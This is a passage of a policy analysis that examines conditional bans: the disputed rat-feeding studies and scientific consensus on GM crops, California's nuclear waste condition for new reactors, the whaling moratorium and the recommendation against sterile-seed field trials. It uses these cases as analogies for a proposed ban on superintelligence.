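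The committee also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where people ate little of it. If GM food were causing a lot of disease, rates should have risen faster in North America. The committee found no such pattern in the diseases it examined, which included several cancers, coeliac disease and autism.

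National trends could hide a small effect, and the committee acknowledged several sources of bias in the data. It said that any new food, GM or not, might have subtle effects that careful scrutiny would miss, and it refused to generalise from two traits to genetic engineering as a whole. It found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but weeds in many places had evolved resistance to glyphosate.

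The European Commission (2010) summarized 50 research projects on GM organisms that had received €200 million from the EU. Its main conclusion, drawn from more than 130 projects over 25 years, was that GM organisms "are not per se more risky than e.g. conventional plant breeding technologies" (quoted in the Global Farmer Network's *Twenty five years of EU biotechnology research*). This claim is about the technique, so it could be true even if a particular GM crop were dangerous.

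Individual scientists mostly agree with these bodies. *The state of the ‘GMO’ debate* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) said GM foods were safe to eat, compared with 37% of the American public. The scientists' 88% would narrowly fail a 90% rule for lifting a ban, even without any manipulation.

### Ten rats in a group

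In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, and his colleagues reported that NK603, a GM maize, had harmed rats. Monsanto developed the maize, which tolerates the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup. Séralini chaired the scientific board of CRIIGEN, a French group that campaigns and does research on genetic engineering, according to *Advocacy Science*.

Monsanto had tested NK603 maize on rats for 90 days. *Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) describes a two-year follow-up with 200 rats. Each sex had one control group and nine treated groups, with ten rats in each group. Three of the treated groups ate different amounts of the maize, three ate maize sprayed with Roundup, and three drank water containing Roundup. The team reported that treated females died two to three times as often as control females and developed large mammary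 tumours more often.

Five of the ten control females had mammary tumours, compared with an average of eight in the treated groups, where the number ranged from six to ten. Three more control rats with tumours would have removed the difference. The results also didn't consistently get worse as the dose increased. Among males that drank Roundup, the number of liver abnormalities fell from 11 at the lowest dose to six at the highest. Séralini and colleagues suggested that Roundup disrupts hormones, an effect that doesn't necessarily grow with the dose.

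They defended the small groups by saying that their study was designed to test long-term toxicity, not cancer. International guidelines call for at least 50 rats of each sex per group in cancer studies. They also pointed out that Monsanto had measured blood and urine from only ten rats per group. That is a reasonable criticism of Monsanto's study, but ten rats are still too few to support claims about tumours and deaths.

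According to *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* (Nicole, 2012), journalists who wanted the paper before publication had to sign an agreement not to contact third parties about it, so they couldn't ask other scientists for comment before writing their first stories. Those stories appeared alongside pictures of rats with enormous tumours. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) later judged the study's design and statistics too poor for use in a safety assessment.

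The journal, *Food and Chemical Toxicology*, retracted the paper in 2013. Its editors found no fraud but said that nobody could draw definite conclusions from so few animals. In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* (Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues, 2014), the team objected that the journal had appointed a former Monsanto employee as an editor after he wrote to complain about the study. This was a conflict of interest, and journals don't usually retract a paper just for being inconclusive. A different editor might have let the paper stand, but the groups would still have been too small to support definite conclusions.

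*Environmental Sciences Europe* republished the paper in June 2014, with an editor's note that republishing it implied no judgement of its content. Other researchers also kept citing the original. *Post retraction citations in context* counted 103 citations, 60 of them after the retraction, though some of those 60 were critical.

### Repeating the experiment with more rats

The European Commission paid for a larger test of the same maize. The project, G-TwYST, ran from April 2014 to April 2018 under a contract worth about €3.8 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *The Seventh Framework Programme* (2022). Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019) report the results. In the two-year cancer study, each group had 50 male and 50 female rats. The control group ate a diet containing 33% conventional maize, and the other groups ate diets containing 11% or 33% NK603 maize that had been either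 sprayed with Roundup or left unsprayed.

| Diet | Males that died early, out of 50 | Females that died early, out of 50 | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional maize | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| 11% NK603 | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| 33% NK603 | 17 | 20 | 37 |
| 11% NK603, sprayed | 18 | 19 | 37 |
| 33% NK603, sprayed | 27 | 17 | 44 |

Significantly more males died on the last diet (27) than in the control group (18; *p* = 0.03). Steinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to weight, because these males became heavier in the second year and overfed rats tend to die earlier of pituitary tumours. About 60% of the males in each group had such tumours.

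That explanation came after the result, so it deserves some suspicion, but chance is also plausible. For each sex, the study compared four treated groups with controls, making eight comparisons in all. If the maize had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one result this strong would be about 22%. Females on the same diet died less often than the controls.

Mammary tumours, the most publicised finding in 2012, did not increase in the same way. Steinberg and colleagues counted 22 among the control females. The same method gives 25 for females fed 33% unsprayed NK603 and 19 for those fed 33% sprayed NK603.

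The team concluded that neither version of the maize had harmed the rats. It ran 3,472 tests for differences between groups across its three feeding trials, and no more than about 5% were significant, as would be expected by chance alone. That could still mean up to about 170 significant differences. An opponent could publicise a dozen of them and ignore the rest, as the tobacco industry publicised studies that suited it and ignored others.

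The larger trial couldn't rule out moderate effects either. If 10% of control rats develop a given tumour, a trial with 50 rats per group has an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate in treated rats reaches about 32%. With 100 rats per group, the rate would have to reach 24%. Researchers testing a chemical would raise the dose to make effects easier to detect, but they can't do this with maize because eating too much of it unbalances a rat's diet.

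An earlier European project, GRACE, lasted three and a half years and involved 19 partners from 13 countries, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. The *G-TwYST / GRACE Policy Brief* (2018) describes the project's four 90-day studies and one-year study of another GM maize, the insect-resistant MON810. A French public project, GMO90+, fed both types of maize to rats for up to six months and reported no biologically meaningful harm.

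Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, responded to G-TwYST in *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603 does not provide evidence of adverse effects on the health of rats* (2018). The group accepted that the maize had produced no clear signs of ill health. But it said the study allowed no conclusions about the safety of food from GM plants, and wasn't fully comparable with Séralini's because it used a different strain of rat and a different design.

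Testbiotech is right that a trial of one GM maize can't establish the safety of all GM food. But the trial is much stronger evidence about NK603 than Séralini's. The difference in rat strain also matters less than it may seem, since 44% of G-TwYST's control females had mammary tumours, close to the 50% in Séralini's. G-TwYST did have other gaps, because it didn't test Roundup in drinking water and even its control diet contained traces of glyphosate.

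Before the results came out, Testbiotech had also alleged that the coordinators of five of six European research projects on GM plants, including GRACE and G-TwYST, had strong ties to institutions affiliated with the industry. Critics can check G-TwYST's analysis because the project put its full pathology report and much of its other data in an open database.

### Three hundred signatures

In 2013 the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility (ENSSER) invited people to sign a statement denying that there was a consensus on the safety of GM organisms. More than 300 had signed by the end of the year. Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues (2015) published the statement as *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* in the journal that had republished Séralini's paper. One of Séralini's coauthors co-wrote the statement. ENSSER announced in a press release (2015) that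 the statement had joined the peer-reviewed literature and "stands as a citable publication".

The statement says the evidence is too scarce and contradictory to establish that GM crops are either safe or dangerous. Signatories needed a doctorate, a law degree or an equivalent, and could be social scientists or legal specialists as well as biologists. Nobody counted how many qualified people declined to sign. If 100,000 people were eligible, the 300 who signed would be 0.3% of them, which is enough to disprove unanimity but not to show that the field is divided.

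Some of the statement's criticisms are sound. Hilbeck and colleagues point out that the European projects weren't designed to test the safety of any particular GM food. The food-safety part of the Commission's report cited only five published animal feeding studies, none of which tested a product on the market or lasted more than 90 days. Anyone who cited the €200 million programme as proof that GM food was safe long term was claiming too much.

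Other arguments in the statement are weaker. Hilbeck and colleagues treat the EU and French government's decision to fund long-term feeding studies as a sign that scientists disagreed. By that reasoning, any attempt to settle a doubt would help to prolong it. They also cite international agreements under which governments assess each GM crop separately. But regulators also assess each new drug separately, and that doesn't mean scientists can't agree about any of them.

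A blog reply, *We Declare No Consensus!* (2015), contrasted the statement with the positions of bodies such as the National Academies and the American Medical Association. It also described the statement's authors as academics, activists and people associated with campaign groups who already publicly opposed the technology. That doesn't answer the point about the five feeding studies. The National Academies' review answered more of the statement the following year. The statement had said there were no epidemiological studies of people who ate GM food, and the review's comparison of disease trends partly filled that gap.

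The two sides also disagree about how to measure consensus. The Cornell Alliance for Science asked volunteers to classify more than 12,000 abstracts. Antoniou and Robinson objected in *Cornell Alliance for Science Evaluation of Consensus on Genetically Modified Food Safety* (2017) that an abstract doesn't contain enough information to judge a study. The objection is sound, although Antoniou had helped to write the 2015 statement and Robinson worked for the campaign group GMWatch.

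The choice of experts, including the balance of disciplines, could also affect a panel's verdict. Hilbeck and colleagues cite a survey of 62 life scientists on the environmental risks of GM crops. Those with industry funding or training in molecular biology were more likely to be positive, while ecologists and publicly funded scientists were more likely to be moderately negative.

*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change and GM food safety* describes an experiment in which telling people that scientists largely agreed GM food was safe made them more likely to think so, because it changed their estimate of how many scientists agreed. A campaign that persuades the public that scientists are divided can therefore affect what people believe about GM food without presenting any new evidence of harm.

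### How the dispute became law

The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In 1999 several member governments said they would block approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused "undue delay".

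The panel also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on particular crops. WTO rules allow temporary restrictions when there isn't enough scientific evidence to assess a risk. The panel held that this exception didn't apply, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these crops. A government therefore could not treat its disagreement with an assessment as a lack of evidence. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

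When approvals resumed, member states repeatedly failed to reach a decision. Approving or rejecting a crop takes a qualified majority, which is now 55% of the states with 65% of the EU's population. If neither side gets one, the decision returns to the European Commission, which has usually approved GM products for import. A deadlock over imports therefore tends to end in permission, whereas under the *Statement on Superintelligence* it would leave the prohibition in place.

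A 2015 directive lets EU member states forbid the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons such as farming policy or land use, without showing a health risk. *Could global norms enable definition of sustainable farming systems in a transformative international trade system?* (2023) reports that 19 of the 27 member states have full or partial bans. The G-TwYST team grew its maize in Canada because the EU had approved NK603 for import but not for cultivation.

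The same 2023 article suggests keeping GM products out of preferential trade agreements while there is no consensus on their safety risks. That would be a new consensus condition, and the article gives no rule for deciding when it is met.

Disagreement about feeding studies also led to EU rules that, since 2013, have required companies to run a 90-day feeding study for each new GM crop. Steinberg and colleagues concluded that GRACE and G-TwYST had provided no scientific basis for requiring one every time, and recommended animal studies only when other tests suggest a specific hazard.

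In the Philippines, Greenpeace and other groups sued to stop field trials of Bt aubergine, which resists an insect pest. In December 2015 the Supreme Court stopped the trials permanently and suspended new applications for GM crops until the government wrote new rules. It relied on scientific uncertainty and the precautionary principle, which allows officials to act against a possible serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. In July 2016 the court set this ruling aside because the trials had ended and their permits had expired before it ruled. The reversal removed the ban but didn't settle how much scientific disagreement a court should require before imposing one.

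The question soon came up again over Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers hope it will reduce vitamin A deficiency in poor countries. Philippine regulators approved it for commercial growing in 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and Bt aubergine until government agencies submitted proof of safety and showed they had followed the law. The regulators had considered their assessments sufficient. Demanding "proof" of safety here raises the same difficulty as demanding that superintelligence be "provably safe".

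In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed to exempt gene-edited plants from most GM rules if their changes are limited and could also have been produced by conventional breeding. Other gene-edited plants would still need approval under the existing system, so the dispute over their safety would continue.

### The opponents' best case

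Independent scientists have not always been free to test GM crops. Hilbeck and colleagues say developers have denied research material to scientists who wouldn't sign contracts giving the developers control over publication. If so, the lack of published findings of harm is weaker evidence that the crops are safe. *Strategic science translation in emerging science* cites a review by Cuhra, which found that many of the GM crops used in feeding studies before approval hadn't been sprayed with glyphosate, although farmers would spray them. Industry had carried out or paid for most of those studies.

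The National Academies recommended public money for independent follow-up studies when early results are unclear. G-TwYST, which tested both sprayed and unsprayed maize, shows that this can work. But it cost nearly €4 million and took four years to test one type of maize, so governments can't do the same for every crop.

Many opponents object to things that a safety study can't measure, such as patents on seed, dependence on a few large companies, or a style of farming that relies on weedkillers. Neither public funding nor a perfect feeding trial would answer these objections. The National Academies found some support for such concerns. In the United States and Brazil, fewer conventional varieties were available where farmers had widely adopted GM ones, and the cost of GM seed could keep poor farmers from buying it.

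Opponents also have good reason to insist on judging each crop separately. A plant that makes a new protein could cause an allergy even if every earlier GM crop was harmless. The National Academies' committee avoided sweeping statements about GM crops for similar reasons. A law that waited for a consensus on "the safety of GM crops" would depend on a question that neither the committee nor Hilbeck and colleagues think has a single answer. Requiring a consensus on one crop and one use would be fairer to both sides.

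### Name your evidence

One way to distinguish honest dissent from manufactured doubt is to ask objectors what evidence would satisfy them, then see whether they accept it when it comes. Séralini and colleagues did name such evidence. They called for two-year feeding trials and described a full cancer study as a sensible next step, which G-TwYST then carried out. Objectors who had asked for such a study could still dispute its quality, but if they found no serious flaw, they should become less worried about NK603.

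Testbiotech accepted the study's main result but denied that the study supported any conclusion about safety, so its response only partly passes. The response would pass more clearly if Testbiotech had specified which strain of rat, group size and diet would support such a conclusion.

The test works best when people name the evidence they want before anyone knows the results. At a meeting in Vienna in December 2014, outsiders urged the G-TwYST team to include a diet with 50% maize, and the team ran a 90-day trial with one. At the project's final conference, someone argued that the maize should have received much more weedkiller. The team replied that this would not reflect normal farming. Such an objection carries more weight if the critic raised it before the experiment.

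Supporters of GM crops should face the same test. Monsanto dismissed differences between rats in its own 90-day study as not biologically meaningful, and EFSA agreed. Both may have been right, but a company that never says how large a difference would be meaningful can dismiss any result. The National Academies recommended that before an animal test, researchers justify how large a difference would matter.

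The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann warn against using tests of this kind to police dissent. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they argue that no one can reliably identify the dissent that harms science and policy, and that trying to can discourage legitimate criticism. They also think much public resistance comes from distrust of scientists or disagreement about values, and that silencing dissenters would resolve neither.

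The GM dispute shows how the test could go wrong. Hilbeck and colleagues wanted studies of people who eat GM food, but said these were impossible in North America because GM food wasn't labelled there. The AAAS board opposed labelling it. It would be unfair to accuse someone of demanding impossible evidence when labelling could have made that evidence easier to collect. An objector may also be unable to name a decisive experiment because the science is too new, or may reject a study because it really is flawed.

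A stubborn objector can also be right, so the test is safer for judging a demand for more evidence than for judging the person making it. A regulator can ask whether a proposed study is feasible and whether its result could change the decision, without deciding whether the critic is sincere.

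## Conditional bans on nuclear plants, whaling and sterile seeds

California has barred new nuclear power plants since 1976, and the ban is supposed to last until there is a way to dispose of nuclear waste. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, has set commercial catch limits at zero since 1986. This was supposed to give scientists time to work out how many whales people could safely catch. In 2000 governments recommended against field trials of sterile seeds until better data could justify them.

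In the dispute over GM crops, the two sides argued mostly about what the evidence showed. With nuclear waste and whaling, it has mattered more who could declare the condition met and who could block that declaration.

### California's waste condition

Section 25524.2 of the California Public Resources Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars the state's energy commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until the commission finds that there is a "demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level nuclear waste, the intensely radioactive material left over from reactor fuel. An authorised federal agency must also have approved that technology or means. The law exempts four reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

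Lifting the ban therefore takes a federal approval and a finding by the state commission, which the state legislature can reject. A company that wants to build a reactor controls none of these steps. It can't meet the condition by designing a safer reactor either, because the section covers only waste. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, says newer designs are safer than traditional ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts*, but that wouldn't satisfy the condition even if true. A working waste repository also wouldn't show that a particular reactor was safe to run or worth its cost.

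The United States has no facility for disposing of high-level waste. The best-known proposal was a repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans* reports that, after a freeze on that project, campaigners against nuclear power predicted that the industry's lobbyists would find it even harder in 2010 to overturn state bans. Anyone who stops a repository in Nevada also keeps California's ban in force, whether they oppose nuclear power or just don't want the waste nearby. The campaigners' prediction shows that they saw this connection, but not that anyone stopped Yucca Mountain for that purpose.

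One of the campaigners, Dave Kraft, compared building reactors without a disposal site to building a skyscraper without bathrooms. That is a reasonable argument for requiring a disposal site first, but someone who makes it should be willing to support a repository somewhere. A person who demanded a repository before any new reactor but opposed every possible site would be asking for a permanent ban.

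Opponents challenged California's law in federal court. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, they argued that Congress had already reserved nuclear power regulation for the federal government. The ban survived, and World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* still lists California among the states that have one.

Some Californians have tried to extend the condition to plants already running. A ballot initiative proposed in 2011 would have barred Diablo Canyon and San Onofre from producing any more electricity until the state commission found that the federal government had approved a method of permanent disposal. This would have closed both plants without anyone having to show that either was dangerous. The sponsors submitted no signatures by the deadline, according to Ballotpedia's *California "Nuclear Waste Act" (2012)*, and a similar proposal followed in 2015.

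### How other states ended their bans

According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), states restrict new nuclear plants in four ways. Some ban construction outright, some require the legislature's approval, some require a referendum, and some bar construction until there is a permanent federal waste repository. Canary Media reports that at least 16 states had restrictions a decade ago. Several have since removed or loosened them.

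| State | Year | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 2016 | Full repeal |
| Kentucky | 2017 | Full repeal |
| Montana | 2021 | Full repeal |
| West Virginia | 2022 | Full repeal |
| Illinois | 2026 | Repeal of the last part of the ban |
| New Jersey | 2026 | Safe storage of waste replaced approved disposal as the condition |

The US Department of Energy lists the first four repeals, and Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* gives the date for Illinois. No repository has opened yet, so legislators had other reasons for these changes. Bloomberg Law connects the earlier repeals with goals for cutting carbon emissions, and Canary Media points to rising demand for electricity and competition with China and Russia. R Street Institute's *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Nuclear Power* also gives better public understanding of nuclear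 safety as a likely reason.

New Jersey is the clearest example of how the waste condition changed. Its old law required a disposal method approved by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) calls that requirement outdated and impossible to meet. The new law lets a state official approve a plant if its waste storage is safe and complies with NRC rules. Storage is a much easier condition to satisfy than disposal because the waste can stay under guard instead of going to a permanent site.

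If the official had announced that storage counted as disposal under the old law, he or she would have been gaming the condition. The legislature instead changed the law openly, so voters who dislike the result know whom to blame. But the decision to allow new plants didn't depend on any discovery about waste.

GAIN, a federal programme that supports nuclear development, reports in *State Activities in Nuclear Overview* (2025) that 12 states still had restrictions on nuclear plants in December 2025, and that seven states had pursued changes to theirs during the year. World Nuclear News now lists eight states with long-standing bans and two, Connecticut and New York, with partial restrictions. Illinois and New Jersey would account for the difference.

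Of the remaining laws, Oregon's most resembles the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* explains that Oregon requires both a federal repository and statewide voter approval, much as the Statement requires both scientific consensus and public buy-in. Opponents of the technology can keep such a ban in place by preventing either condition from being met. The institute, which represents the industry, says Minnesota is waiting for a federal repository, while the Department of Energy says the state has banned new reactors outright. Both forms of ban have the same effect as long as no repository exists.

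### A pause on whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted its moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. The measure needed three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, so 24 would have been enough. The moratorium is paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, which contains the whaling treaty's detailed rules. According to the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule*, the paragraph sets commercial catch limits at zero and requires the IWC to keep this provision "under review, based upon the best scientific advice". The IWC also had to assess the effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision" by 1990 at the latest.

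Paragraph 10(e) does not specify what evidence would end the ban. The members had to consider allowing some whaling, but they would not have to agree to it, however encouraging the whale surveys were. The paragraph sets a deadline for a review but no consequence for missing it or for reaching no decision.

Many of the governments that supported the moratorium described it as temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) quotes British delegates saying in 1981 that they had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Spain called it a temporary interruption. Joji Morishita worked at a Japanese fisheries research institute and was arguing for whaling, so he had reason to choose quotations that suited him. But he also quotes the British saying in 1979 that whaling should resume only if stocks recovered and methods of killing improved. This helps the other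 side, because it shows that objections about cruelty were part of the debate before the moratorium began, rather than invented after the scientists had finished their work.

### The catch procedure

One reason for the moratorium was that scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers to set safe catch limits with the method then in use. The IWC's Scientific Committee spent eight years developing a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure. Hammond and Donovan (2024) say in *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* that it is based on explicitly accounting for scientific uncertainty.

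The core of the procedure is a formula called the Catch Limit Algorithm. It sets a quota of zero for any whale population below 54% of its size before whaling began. Above that level, it sets quotas that should let the population grow to more than 70% of its original size in the long run.

The committee tested the formula on simulated whale populations. Scientists set the true number of whales in a simulation, so they can feed the formula inaccurate data and see whether the quotas it produces would deplete the population, without risking real whales.

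The IWC's scientific committee, made up of about 100 scientists, unanimously recommended the procedure, but the IWC declined to adopt it at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto. Philip Hammond, a British expert on whale and seal populations, resigned as the committee's chairman. In his resignation letter he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if the IWC treated its unanimous recommendations "with contempt". He told The Independent that the reasons for the refusal were political. The newspaper's article, *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, said the anti-whaling majority wanted to prolong the moratorium indefinitely, however healthy the stocks.

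Hammond also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have committed the IWC to ending the moratorium. The IWC would still have had to debate humane killing and an observer scheme. Its members could therefore have accepted the scientists' procedure and still opposed whaling for other reasons, as they did the following year.

Peter Taylor, a member of a group of independent scientists in Wales, disagreed with Hammond in a letter to the newspaper. Taylor argued in *Politics and science in the whaling debate* that adopting the procedure would have been just as political as refusing it. He said outside scientists found the procedure almost impenetrable and nobody beyond the committee had established that it worked. He also worried that it might reduce minke whales, the one species he thought still abundant, to "unacceptable levels" while nominally protecting them.

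Taylor's request for an outside check was reasonable, and the US government's fisheries agency supplied one that October. Its panel of independent reviewers found the formula "robust and conservative" in the trials so far. The panel thought it was safe to use for a short period, followed by a thorough review, but wanted more trials before it would have full confidence. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Whaling* (1994) suggested that the IWC adopt the procedure in principle but calculate no quotas until those trials were complete.

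The panel's finding largely answers Taylor's doubt about whether the procedure worked, though it also shows that the committee had agreed unanimously before some of the testing was finished. A formula can keep a minke whale population above 54% of its original size, but governments still have to decide whether that is enough.

### From counting whales to watching whalers

In 1994 the International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure as the completed scientific part of a wider Revised Management Scheme, and noted the committee's view that the concerns arising from the American review had been "adequately addressed". But it said that nobody should use the procedure until the whole scheme was in the Schedule. Under its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), members still had to agree on inspectors and observers, international cooperation in surveys, and a way to keep total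 catches within the limits.

Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994) suggested that the whaling moratorium might end within a year, but it is still in force 32 years later.

The members had good reason to ask for inspectors, because they had just learned that the Soviet Union had failed to report large numbers of the whales it killed. A catch limit protects whales only if whalers obey it. The procedure also uses past catches to set quotas, so false reports can distort future quotas.

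Negotiations over inspection went on for 12 years. *The 'moratorium'*, by the International Whaling Commission, lists questions still open in 2001, including how many observers to put on boats, whether whalers should report daily or weekly, who should keep DNA records of the whales killed, and who should pay. In 2004 the commission's chairman, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, presented a compromise. It would have put observers or inspectors on most boats, checked whale meat on sale against DNA records, confined whaling to national waters for an initial period of perhaps five years, and set a date for the moratorium to end.

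Some governments objected that the safeguards were too weak, and further negotiation could have met that objection. Governments also disagreed about whether completing the scheme should lead to the end of the moratorium. A government that rejected any such link could take part in the talks for years without ever intending to allow whaling.

In 2005 Japan proposed a version of the scheme that would have lifted the moratorium. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast for or against but received 23, with 5 abstentions. The following year, the members concluded that the talks had reached an impasse and planned no further collective work.

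The IWC had meanwhile created a separate ban that didn't depend on science. Since 1994 its Southern Ocean Sanctuary has prohibited commercial whaling around Antarctica "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales there. According to Morishita, outside experts commissioned by the Scientific Committee concluded in 2004 that the sanctuary was not ecologically justified, lacked measurable goals and did nothing about threats such as pollution. Morishita is right that this ban has a different basis from paragraph 10(e), but its supporters did not hide this or present the ban as a pause until whale numbers recovered.

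### Why the defenders don't trust the whalers

*The whaling issue* (Clapham, Childerhouse and colleagues, 2007) makes the most detailed case for keeping the moratorium. It grants that some whales are abundant, but says the problem for many people is that the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself or to assess whale stocks honestly.

The Soviet Union killed well over 100,000 whales illegally between 1947 and 1973 and nearly wiped out the right whales of the eastern North Pacific. No international observer scheme existed until 1971, and even after it began, Japanese inspectors on at least one Soviet ship failed to report that it had exceeded its quota. Japanese coastal whalers falsified their own records of sperm whales and, until at least 1987, of Bryde's whales.

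The whaling side also produced much of the disputed science. Between 1987 and April 2006 Japan killed 9,559 whales under research permits, which the treaty allows. According to Clapham and colleagues, Japan's estimates for humpback whales in one part of the Antarctic rose from 16,211 to 33,010 between successive surveys about two years apart. The Scientific Committee puts the fastest plausible growth at 10.6% a year, which would have produced only about 19,800 whales. Japan attributed the increase to whales moving into the area, but Clapham and colleagues say no data support a movement on that scale.

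Estimates of the Antarctic minke whale population were also uncertain. The committee agreed on 760,000 in 1990, but analyses of later surveys suggested a number as much as 65% lower. An error of this size can determine whether a quota allows any catch. If a population numbered 10,000 before whaling, a current estimate of 7,600 would allow a catch, but an estimate 65% lower, or 2,660, would be far below the 54% floor.

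These doubts justify caution about particular quotas but not a permanent zero quota for every population, because the procedure was designed to cope with uncertain numbers. Several of the paper's authors worked for the American and Australian governments, which oppose commercial whaling, and they were replying to an earlier article by Morishita. Their claim that Japan refused real transparency in the monitoring of catches and markets is harder to answer. If they are right, the whaling countries could have removed one of the main obstacles by accepting stricter observers, and were partly responsible for the deadlock.

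Some defenders of the ban would oppose whaling even under perfect inspection. The British government now opposes all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous peoples, according to the UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*. Its minister for oceans calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*. This is a serious moral objection that a survey of whale numbers can't answer, and it differs from the position British delegates described in 1981.

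So the whaling ban is only partly a case of false blocking. By 1994 scientists had essentially solved the technical problem that the moratorium was meant to give them time to solve. The members never agreed on how to solve the inspection problem, and some of them would have kept the ban even if they had.

### Votes, aid and withdrawal

The IWC now has 89 member governments. If all of them vote, lifting the moratorium takes 67 votes, so 23 governments can block it. If the moratorium were ever lifted, the same rule would let 23 governments block its return. Opponents of commercial whaling therefore have a reason to refuse even a limited trial, since they might not be able to reverse it.

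A compromise proposed in 2010 would have kept paragraph 10(e) but tolerated whaling for ten years in exchange for a substantial cut in catches. Campaigners argued that it would in effect end the moratorium. Morishita says fewer whales would have died under the deal, and thinks the moratorium's symbolic importance made agreement almost impossible. His reading is plausible, but opponents could also have feared that the moratorium would not be restored after ten years of official whaling.

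Money may influence votes on the other side. Antigua and Barbuda has never whaled commercially and voted for the moratorium in 1982, but it is now one of the most prominent advocates of ending it. In 2024 its commissioner answered a question about a possible bargain with Japan by citing more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and asking, "Is that wrong?", according to OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*. OceanCare campaigns against whaling, and the remark doesn't prove that the aid changed the country's vote. A poll commissioned by a local ocean charity and cited by OceanCare found that 64% of the islands' residents opposed commercial whaling and 68% hadn't known that their government supported it.

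Antigua and Barbuda tried again at the IWC's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026, with a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales. It would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Grenada withdrew the resolution on the last day and the moratorium stayed in place.

Countries that want to whale have found ways around the moratorium. Norway objected to it, as the treaty allowed, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the treaty, and was free to whale commercially in its own waters about six months later. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that the IWC had never properly considered changing the moratorium, despite its obligation to do so by 1990.

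Japan told the IWC's Scientific Committee that it would hunt only minke, Bryde's and sei whales and would calculate its catch limits with the Revised Management Procedure (Japan, 2020). The IWC wouldn't use that procedure without international inspection, but Japan now uses it outside the IWC, and the inspection scheme was never agreed. Whales in the Antarctic benefited because Japan stopped hunting there. The other members could tolerate Japan's departure because a country that whales in its own waters does limited damage elsewhere. Leaving a ban on superintelligence would be much less tolerable if one country's system could endanger everyone.

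### Sterile seeds

Genetic use restriction technologies let a seed company control how people use its plants. The best-known type, which critics call Terminator, makes the next generation of seeds sterile, so farmers can't plant seed saved from their harvest. Another type controls a particular trait of the plant.

In 2000 the member governments of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting living things and using them sustainably, recommended that countries not approve field tests of these plants until "appropriate scientific data can justify such testing". They set a stricter condition for commercial use, which was to wait until strictly controlled assessments had examined the effects on ecology, society, biodiversity, food security and health, and someone had validated the conditions for "safe and beneficial use".

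*Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000), published in a conservation journal, called this a moratorium. Opponents of the technology thought it was too weak. The campaign organisation then known as RAFI accused a minority of delegates from rich countries of abdicating their responsibility for food security (ETC Group, 2000). The decision was a recommendation, and it left countries free to choose a complete moratorium. It did not create a body to decide when the data were good enough, so each government could judge for itself, and one government's refusal could not prevent another from going ahead.

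The decision does risk the circularity that Dean Ball sees in a ban on superintelligence, because some of the evidence it calls for is hard to collect without field trials. It invites countries to study whether sterile seeds could stop genes spreading from crops to other plants, and whether they could harm small populations of threatened wild relatives. Researchers can use laboratories and greenhouses to study the genes, the chemicals that switch them on, and the plants themselves, but they can't easily reproduce the way wind and insects carry pollen across a real landscape.

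The requirement isn't entirely circular, since the decision allows a field test once earlier data justify it. A researcher could show in a greenhouse that the sterility mechanism almost never fails, then ask for a small, isolated outdoor trial, then a larger one. This sequence works only if a regulator says how low the failure rate must be. The decision gives no figure, so a regulator who didn't want a trial could always ask for more greenhouse work.

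It is harder to tell whether this held back research. The decision discouraged field trials by design, but it encouraged other studies. The convention's records list later reports on potential effects, with the UN Food and Agriculture Organization covering farming systems and an expert group covering small farmers and indigenous communities. A shortage of field trials after 2000 would not prove that the decision caused it, because companies might have dropped an unpopular product for commercial reasons.

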